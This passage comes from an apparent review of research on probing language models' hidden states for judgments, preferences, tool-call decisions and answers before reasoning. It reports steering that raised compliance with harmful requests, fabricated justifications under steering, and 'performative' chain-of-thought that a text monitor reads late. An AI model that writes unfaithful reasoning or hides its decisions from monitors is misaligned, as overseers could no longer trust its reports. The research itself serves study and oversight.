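In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found a similar sequence with multiple-choice questions. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict the winning option out of four, using about 2,400 school science questions. In the training prompts the first option was always A, the second always B, and so on, so a probe could learn either the option's position or its letter. They then shuffled the letters without moving the options and applied the same probes.

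In the middle layers, probes on the line break after the last option still identified the position but not the letter, while in the late layers, probes on the tokens just before the answer identified the letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and then look up its letter. Both sets of probes had the same labels, so what each probe learned depended on where its hidden state came from. When Wong and colleagues copied the probed component from one prompt into another, it affected the output only at the last token before the answer. Probes could therefore read the early signal even though it did not control the letter on its own.

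Jang and colleagues separate judgments from verdicts only in what a linear probe can read from hidden states, and they don't claim to have shown how models turn one into the other. Their steering experiments used the original direction, not the repaired one. All their tasks have two possible judgments and short responses, and their models range from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The problem was strong in the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose probe fell to 0.42 under negation. Removing the subspace brought it to within 0.007 of a probe trained on that condition.

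### Questions that fail in their ordinary form

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary Yes/No question worked well, but unusual instructions caused problems. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied a case where even the ordinary question fails. Their prompts describe invented worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and ask yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The right answer follows from the description.

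Nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 35% and 53% of 80 such questions correctly. A logistic-regression probe, trained with external labels on prompts that agreed with common sense, was at least 96.9% accurate for every model. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B showed the same gap, so instruction tuning did not cause it.

Ding and Zhang then kept the description and changed how the model had to respond. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on a plain question about whether one thing caused the other. It scored 58.8% and 71.3% on two formats that expressed the direction as an arrow, and 98.8% on a lettered choice between "A causes B" and "B causes A". As with Jang and colleagues, the symbols used for the answers mattered little. Replacing Yes and No with True and False, or with their Chinese equivalents, left the gap between probe and answer above 59 percentage points.

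Answers to the plain question would be useless as self-labels here, while answers to the two-way choice would be almost as good as external labels. But letters are not always the better format. Jang and colleagues found that verdicts in the A/B format were slightly worse than Yes and No (0.744 against 0.788). The two-way choice also requires less of the model, which only has to say which of two things affects the other.

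The probe's 96.9% should be treated with caution because each question had a partner with cause and effect swapped, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the form of the question. They consider a more carefully controlled set of items better evidence. The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model made no errors on that set, but the model also answered every item correctly, so these items support the probe without reproducing the gap between its accuracy and the model's.

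The interventions were also inconclusive. Shifting hidden states along the direction that separated the paired questions changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole hidden state at layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1%). Because all 42 had been wrong, any switch from one answer to the other counted as a correction, though control replacements corrected far fewer.

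Two studies got different results on how well a probe carries over to new wordings. Ding and Zhang rewrote their prompts in five ways. Probes trained separately on each version were at least 95% accurate, but a probe trained on one version and tested on another averaged 67.2%. Jang and colleagues applied their probe to five unrelated wordings of the ordinary question, and it scored 0.810, compared with 0.814 for a new probe.

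The fitting method may explain part of this. Jang and colleagues tried logistic regression with penalties of different strengths. With a strong penalty, it scored 0.84 under the Yes/No question and 0.81 in the B/A format. With a weak penalty, nominally the setting Ding and Zhang used, it scored 0.79 and 0.62. A weakly penalized probe can fit details of one prompt that are absent from the next. The two studies also made different changes, since Ding and Zhang reworded the material as well as the instruction.

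### Adding a question or rewording the statement

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed after a question such as "Is the following correct?" They used external labels and did not look at the model's answers. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question had directions nearly at right angles, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements failed badly when the question was added. Probes trained with differently worded questions had very similar directions, even when one question asked for TRUE or FALSE and another asked about the ability to evaluate the statement.

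The similarity between questions fits Jang and colleagues' finding that response symbols matter little. The right angles fit their results less well, because their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.741 to 0.730 when they moved it from the end of the proposed answer to the position just before the verdict. Poulis and colleagues' methods may explain the difference. They used logistic regression, whose weights can change a lot without much change in the underlying representation, and they put the question before the statement, where it can affect how the model reads every word. Either way, a probe trained on bare statements needs testing before use on prompts with a question.

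At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to bare factual statements, but its mean AUROC on them was 0.96 when the prompts included a question. Asking the model to assess correctness may lead it to represent different kinds of correctness more similarly.

Adding information to the prompt has a comparable effect across layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between truth directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, for four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle ones. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned, the directions moved apart again in the later layers of three of the models, much as Jang and colleagues' conditions diverged in late layers.

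Haller and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the statements. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, put clauses in an unusual order, negated the sentences, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score means that the hidden states no longer separate true from false well, not that an old probe failed to transfer.

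The lower the probability the model assigned to the altered text, the worse the probes performed. This held for all ten models and four datasets, and also for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Negation did not hurt the non-linear probes' performance, which suggests that earlier probes failed on negated sentences because of the probes themselves rather than the hidden states. Translation made performance considerably worse, even though the models assigned the translated text no lower a probability.

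Jang and colleagues' retrained probes scored almost the same when the instruction changed (0.805 under negation, against 0.815). A model's judgment thus seems fairly stable when the question changes and much less so when the statement does. The comparison is loose, because a typing error or a poor translation can remove information the model needs, while a new instruction leaves the statement intact.

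For Llama-3.1-8B on simple true-or-false sentences, the AUROC of the model's forced answers, P(True), fell with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for linear probes on the hidden states. Self-labels collected from awkwardly written statements would therefore lose quality faster than the hidden states they are meant to describe.

Negating the statement can also show whether a model that gives a wrong verdict misjudged the statement or misreported its judgment. *Represented but misread* tested this on sentences about cities. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained with external labels on negated sentences separated true from false perfectly. The models' own margins did much worse, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus. In both models, probes trained on the affirmative sentences ranked the negated ones backwards. After supervised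 fine-tuning on example dialogues, the models' answers were almost always right.

*Represented but misread* copied hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find where the improvement from fine-tuning came from. In OLMo 2, copying only the states of the statement's tokens at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, those tokens accounted for at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement. A gap between probe and answer can therefore have different causes in different models. Jang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, where the change seen in OLMo 2 would already have happened. A self-labelled probe trained on the base version of Apertus, using its margins on the negated sentences, would have learned to rank those sentences backwards, although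 the hidden states just before the answer fully encoded whether they were true.

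## Choices and preferences that have no external label

Some targets have no label other than the model's own output, such as whether it prefers writing a story to solving an equation, or whether it will call a search tool before it replies. Because the output defines these targets, self-labels for them cannot be wrong. The important questions are whether the output stays the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change, and whether the direction a probe finds affects what the model does.

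### From forced choices to scores

A choice between two tasks gives a label for the pair, but a probe that reads one task at a time needs a number for each task. Researchers therefore collect many pairwise choices and fit a score, called a utility, to each task. In a common version, the probability of choosing task i over task j is

P(i over j) = σ(u_i − u_j)

where u_i and u_j are the utilities and σ is the function that turns a margin into a probability. A Thurstonian model replaces σ with a similar S-shaped curve from the normal distribution.

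Suppose a model chooses ten times between each pair of three tasks.

| Pair | Choices | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Story over equation | 7 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Equation over phishing email | 8 of 10 | 1.39 |
| Story over phishing email | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |

Only differences between utilities matter, so we can set the phishing email's utility to 0. The equation's utility is then about 1.4, and the story's is 0.85 higher, at about 2.2. These values predict that the model will choose the story over the email 90% of the time, as it does.

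Now suppose the model chooses the story over the equation, the equation over the email, and the email over the story, each 7 times out of 10. Every task wins equally often, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. Utilities can therefore predict choices on new pairs only if the choices are fairly consistent with one another. An experimenter can check this without external labels. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, and all 28 combinations of model and subject passed.

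The order of the options needs the same care as in yes-or-no questions. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option chooses each task about half the time, so the bias only adds noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair in both orders, with several wordings and two random letters as labels. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found large position biases in several models and removed their effect from the scores.

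### A probe for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on utilities of this kind. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from hidden states. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for setting the penalty on large weights and 1,000 for testing.

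The hidden states came from prompts that contained a single task. The model had no A or B to output there, so the probe could not succeed by reading the upcoming letter. Taking the labels from one prompt and the hidden states from another is the least circular of the arrangements discussed earlier.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of unseen tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
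| The same, for topics absent from training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in the chance of choosing a task when steered | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe could predict utilities well by recognising topics, since models generally assign high utility to writing stories and low utility to harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text-embedding model. The second probe predicted the utilities less well than the first, and the gap widened on new topics.

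A better test is to change what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. When the prompt included a sentence like "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted in line with the model's choices (correlation of about 0.95). In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

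The researchers also told the models to adopt personas, or characters with their own tastes, including an "evil" one that enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and took the probe's score at the end of the response. By default, the probe on Gemma scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 higher. The text-embedding probe still scored the harmful versions lower under that persona.

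This reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in Gemma, the difference shrank but kept its sign. The text-embedding probe also reversed in another test, where the prompt told the model to lie, so some reversals can come from the text alone.

Probes trained on the default persona transferred imperfectly to others. The default probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, although the default persona's own utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with them. In all 42 pairings of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The predictions still correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona used in training (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona in the prompt (0.43). Transfer nearly disappeared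 when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic instead of prompting it, with the default probe's predictions having a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities.

To steer the model's choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states of the first task's tokens and subtracted it from those of the second. In Gemma, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one. Random directions had no effect. The probe's direction also changed behaviour that hadn't been used to find it. Adding it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless ones.

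But Gemma does not depend on this direction. Ablating it left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, while ablating random directions left only 75% to 96% unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many directions contribute to a choice and that a random ablation may damage some of them. Steering failed in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there than in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but it is a clear example of a direction that predicts choices well without controlling them.

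Reading the tasks one at a time helped because a probe trained on hidden states from two-task prompts could have learned the position of the task the model would choose. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of a two-task prompt and copied it into a prompt listing the same tasks in the opposite order. The model's choice switched about 84% of the time. It still switched 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so the copied state seems to have partly encoded which position to choose.

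### An axis for good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction shared by many kinds of evaluation. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" by answering A or B. They then found the first principal component of the hidden states just before the answer, the direction along which those states vary most. This requires no training labels. They used the model's answers only to choose a balanced set of 134 statements and to decide which end of the direction meant support.

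At layer 28, positions along this "judgment axis" correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions. To get a valence axis, Lu and colleagues had the model classify 80 words, such as "Gain" and "Loss", as positive or negative, and took the first principal component of its hidden states. They made a third axis from statements about alphabetical order, which the model judged right or wrong. The words' positions on the valence and judgment axes correlated at 0.964, and the alphabetical statements' positions on the third axis and the judgment axis correlated at 0.995. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" along a common dimension, which they name the Valence-Assent Axis.

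These correlations make the axes look more alike than they are. The valence and alphabetical-order vectors themselves correlated with the judgment axis at only 0.556 and 0.640. Even two directions at right angles can produce matching scores for each item, as in the earlier example of two numbers that always agree.

Steering is better evidence of something shared. Adding the judgment axis made the model rate news headlines as more positive, whether it answered with the letters M and N or with a number from 0 to 9. It also shifted the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". So the direction is not specific to the letters A and B. The favourable option came first in every prompt with letters, but Lu and colleagues varied the order of the word pairs, which rules out a simple preference for the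 first option. They did not reverse the number scale, so a test in which 0 means complete support would still be useful.

Alphabetical order does have external labels, so Lu and colleagues could compare how well scores along the axis predicted the models' answers with how well they predicted the truth.

| Model | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the truth | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
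| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models tested, the scores predicted the answers better than they predicted the truth. Mistral-7B's answers were about as accurate as chance, but its scores still ranked most true statements above false ones, which suggests a badly placed threshold. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, whose scores followed the truth more closely than its answers did.

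The axis also affected reasoning. When Lu and colleagues steered the 14-billion-parameter model towards a wrong answer, it often wrote a false justification first. For example, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet, and that "ice" therefore comes before "house".

Gilg and colleagues found a similar overlap in a preference probe trained only on choices between tasks. In Gemma, the probe scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on average. When the prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. The probe seems to track what suits the model's current role, which for a helpful assistant usually includes being truthful. A self-labelled truth probe could learn the same thing, and tests that never change the role would not reveal it.

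### Decisions before they are written

A linear probe can always reproduce an answer from the hidden state just before it, but may not be able to predict a reasoning model's decision from the hidden state before its chain of thought. Hundreds of tokens may come between that state and the decision, and the model usually samples them at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. A probe that predicts the decision this early has found a tendency that persists through the reasoning. This is less circular than reading the answer as the model produces it, but the tendency may simply come from an obvious feature of the prompt.

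In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, and labelled each request by whether the model called a tool. Logistic-regression probes on the hidden state before the first reasoning token predicted these labels with AUROCs above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUROC dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end.

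They also computed a difference of means from the early hidden states and used it to steer the model on 100 held-out requests in each direction. The table shows the share of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength.

| | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

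Steering with a true-or-false direction from an unrelated task changed no decisions. When steering did induce a tool call, the model often produced a made-up reason for it. For example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available. It originally answered that it could not, but with steering it wrote that the user wanted the volume set to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that models can decide before they reason. The steering is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because they kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reasoning. The steering therefore shows that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the early hidden state had already determined it.

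Some When2Call requests come with an empty list of tools, so a probe could predict that the model won't call a tool just by detecting the empty list. For BFCL, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined one collection in which the available tools are irrelevant to the request with another in which they solve it. The mismatch between request and tools in the first collection may be easy to detect from the words alone. A text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of the probe's AUROC comes from such cues.

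*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene, and compared probes on their hidden states with a classifier that used word frequencies in the prompt. The probes were only modestly better than the classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterward. High probe accuracy before reasoning may therefore mean only that the prompt makes the decision predictable.

How well a probe predicts an answer also depends on how much the model needs to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict five models' final answers before the models reasoned. The AUROC was at least 0.988 for questions about anachronisms but only 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. This fits the idea that the models worked out many of the deduction answers while writing out their reasoning.

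A probe in the middle of a chain of thought can also fail by detecting the candidate the model is about to name instead of its final answer. When a model considers several candidates, its hidden state just before each name must contain the information needed to write that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the model's final answer. They used puzzles with several candidates and took the hidden states at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one.

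The first was 96.6% accurate, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing among them all. The difference between the two gains is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

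Han and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B on general exam questions. Their probe, which could combine all the earlier tokens, predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next candidate. Because the model, the task and the probe all changed, they could not tell which change made the difference. The results might also help explain the early drop in the tool-call study. A single hidden state during reasoning may mostly encode the next few words, even if the model's tendency to call a tool has not changed.

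**Forcing an early answer.** *Reasoning Theater* compares its many-token probe with two other ways to predict a model's answer before it finishes reasoning. In the first, forced answering, the researchers cut off the chain of thought, add its end marker and the start of an answer, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. In the second, they give the unfinished text to another language model, the monitor, and ask which answer the first model seems to have settled on.

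On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started lower and improved more gradually. The study measures the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rises and how fast each other method's does. A value near zero means that the two improve at similar rates.

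| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

*Reasoning Theater* concludes that much of the reasoning on easy questions is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still undecided. The contrast between easy and hard questions is convincing for DeepSeek-R1 and less so for GPT-OSS. The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions to give no answer unless the text clearly favours one.

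A forced early answer is the answer the model would give if it had to stop, which can differ from the one it gives later. In two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probes did not show this decline. Forced early answers can be poor labels for a model's eventual decision because the model may never have been stopped mid-reasoning during training. Where the probe works, it can be used to shorten reasoning. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

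### Self-reports compared with probes

Researchers also ask models to rate their own states, for example how happy they are from 0 to 9. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) tested whether such ratings agree with probes. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built each probe from responses written under opposite instructions, such as to be sad or happy, without using the ratings as labels. The probe was the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses, with each component rescaled by its variance.

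After each turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating. They took one probe reading averaged over the model's previous response, before the question, and another at the token where the rating would begin.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating per standard deviation of probe score, in standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Variance in ratings explained, where the association was positive and significant | 2.0% | 13.6% |

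The ranges cover the four states, averaged over the models. The later reading is partly circular, because the model computes the rating at that token. As a control, Martorell and Bianchi replaced the rating question with the user's next real message and read the probe at the same position. The association was then between −0.02 and 0.04, so the stronger association depended on the rating question.

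Asking the model for a rating also changed the state the researchers were trying to measure. It moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the last response. The shift is a problem because its size varied between conversations, which changed the order of the scores. The median correlation between probe scores at the start of consecutive responses fell from 0.50 to 0.12 when a rating question came between them.

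Steering along a probe's direction changed the corresponding rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the models use something along these directions. However, the ratings were not very specific. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, where picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A model's rating of itself was also nearly as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings did not match the state before the question any better.

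A self-labelled probe trained on these ratings, using hidden states from after the question, might predict the ratings well without detecting the state that the question was meant to measure. The preference probe avoided this problem by using hidden states from the task alone. Its target was also easier to predict because each utility combined many choices and the tasks ranged from stories to harmful requests, while the ratings came from single questions about much subtler differences.

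### Whether a forced choice creates a preference

A forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When the models compared abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, they chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas the rates varied widely. Some Mistral models almost always chose a neutral answer, while Llama models mostly still chose one of the two actions.

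This suggests that many forced choices reflect a weak preference or none. But some of the neutral answers may come from the format, as when models chose an irrelevant third option in the logic questions described earlier. "Depends" is also a reasonable answer to a general question about truthfulness and privacy, even for a model that would choose consistently if given the details.

Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by each model's abstract choices and again by its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2 when the abstract choices were also forced. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and those neutral answers were left out of the ranking. The forced choices in the dilemmas therefore followed a pattern that could be predicted from the model's unforced abstract choices.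 When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking.

Forcing a choice is most misleading when the experimenter asks about each pair only once. If the experimenter randomly samples several answers with the options in both orders, a model that is indifferent between the story and the equation should choose each about half the time, and the fitted utilities will be about equal. If the model answers once, in a fixed order, whichever option the wording favours will look like a preference. Letting the model reason first may also change its choice. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses one prompt that permits only "A" or "B" and another that asks the model to reason before it chooses.

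A model's choices may not reduce to one score per task, even when they are consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If so, a probe trained on a single set of utilities would learn a mixture of those rankings.

Some studies give the choice consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the model has to carry out the task it picks, so it cannot state a preference without acting on it, although it is unclear whether a model minds doing a tedious task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether preferred outcomes motivate a model. The prompt says that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if the model's entry wins a competition. If utilities worked as incentives, entries written for outcomes the model ranks highly should beat those written for outcomes it ranks low.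 The study reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, so utilities that predict choices well need not affect how hard a model tries.

The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues provides some evidence against the objection. It read hidden states from prompts that offered no choice, so the choice question could not have created the information in them. But the question did shape the utilities that the probe learned to predict, and it may have added distinctions between tasks that the model would otherwise treat alike. An experimenter could test this by letting the model call two tasks equal and comparing the probe's scores for them. If the scores differ as much as they do for pairs where the model freely chooses one task, either the model's neutral answers are unreliable or the probe has learned distinctions that are not preferences.

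## Tests of elicitation without true labels

A model's answers to factual questions can be wrong, unlike its choices between tasks. Researchers would still like to use those answers on questions that people cannot check, such as whether a long chain of computer commands hides an attack. They hope to get the model's best judgment instead of an imitation of what human raters would approve. Wen, Ankner and colleagues argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that pretrained models have already learned concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness. If so, training only needs to bring these concepts out, and labels from people who know less than the model could do harm.

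Internal Coherence Maximization and bootstrapped few-shot prompting attempt elicitation with the model's own labels instead of true ones. They put these labels in a prompt as examples, or fine-tune the model on them, and then read the model's output rather than training a probe. Their results show how good such labels can be, but we can only infer what a probe would learn from them.

### Labels that predict one another

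Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), introduced by Wen and colleagues, starts with unlabelled claims and a base model, which has had no training beyond predicting text. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α · Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label when the prompt contains all the others. The last term counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as True for two different answers to the same arithmetic problem. This term stops the search from giving every claim the same label, which would also be easy to predict. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

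Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The labels False, True, False, True contain no contradiction and follow one idea of harmlessness. If the model assigns each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three, the log probabilities sum to 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no common idea and each gets 50%, the sum is −2.77. Reversing all four labels would also avoid contradictions, but the model assigns the reversed labels lower probabilities because it has learned what "harmless" means.

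Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM changes them step by step.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the claims labelled so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls.

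At the start, the search has an 82% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 2. After 1,000 steps, the chance is about 21%. Accepting some of these changes lets the search escape a poor early set of labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started it with wrong labels on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on external labels or on ICM's labels. It also shows the accuracy of probes trained by contrast-consistent search, which requires only that paired answers get opposite scores.

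| Task | External labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Better of two responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

ICM also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. It failed, as intended, on a task where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem could lead the search to that rule.

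The TruthfulQA result relies partly on true labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency check on this dataset uses them to decide which answers must share a label. If one answer in a group is easy for the model to classify as false, the check can correct the labels of the rest. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples, and a user without true labels would not have known when to stop.

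Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model, which scores responses during further training. They then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

**Coherent errors.** ICM's labels work better in a prompt than equally accurate but less coherent labels with random errors. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* by having a model predict the majority answer to survey questions in a country or political group. ICM's labels did better by about eight percentage points on both survey datasets.

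This advantage may not carry over to probes. In the earlier label-noise example, random errors only shortened the difference-of-means direction, while systematic errors changed what it measured. Random errors may mislead a model that reads a hundred examples in a prompt, but a probe would average them out and be harmed more by coherent errors.

### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter by building simpler methods from them. In one of these, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model first answers some questions without examples (zero-shot). The experimenter puts a sample of those answers, half labelled True and half False, into a new prompt, and the model labels another set of questions. Those labels become the examples for the next round.

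Suppose the first round uses the answers to statements A and B as examples for C and D, and the second uses the new labels of C and D as examples for A and B.

| | Statement | Truth | Margin without examples | Margin with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The capital of New Zealand is Auckland | False | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | The capital of Japan is Osaka | False | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| C | The capital of Turkey is Istanbul | False | −0.5 | 0.5 |
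| D | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | True | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without examples, the model gets only A wrong. The prompt for C and D then presents Auckland as True and Osaka as False, which fits the rule that the largest city is the capital. Suppose these examples add 1 to the margin of any statement that names a country's largest city and subtract 1 from the margins of the others. C becomes True and D becomes False, so the error on A has caused two more. In the second round, the labels of C and D fit the same rule, so the margin of A rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the model becomes more confident in its original mistake. Three of the four labels are now wrong, but each is easy to predict from the others, so ICM could also give this set a high score.

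The same process can correct errors when there are more examples and most of them are right. On the datasets that Wen and colleagues used, bootstrapping with a consistency check closed 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot answers and prompts with many true labels. But two examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of that gap, so much of the gain comes from showing a base model what kind of answer to give.

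*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the two methods perform similarly. It argues that simple bootstrapping approximately maximizes coherence. Coherence differs from ICM's mutual predictability in that each label has to follow only from earlier ones.

When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, accuracy with true labels rose by about 10 percentage points. With the model's own labels, accuracy mostly did not rise, and in some runs it fell to 50–55%.

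### A harder set of tests

Those benchmarks favour methods that don't use true labels. They contain roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim has a right answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lack one of these properties. They tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without letting the models reason before answering.

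| Method | Supervision | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | None | The model's margin |
| Bootstrapped answers | The model's earlier answers | The margin after examples |
| Contrast-consistent search | Paired answers must get opposite scores | A linear probe |
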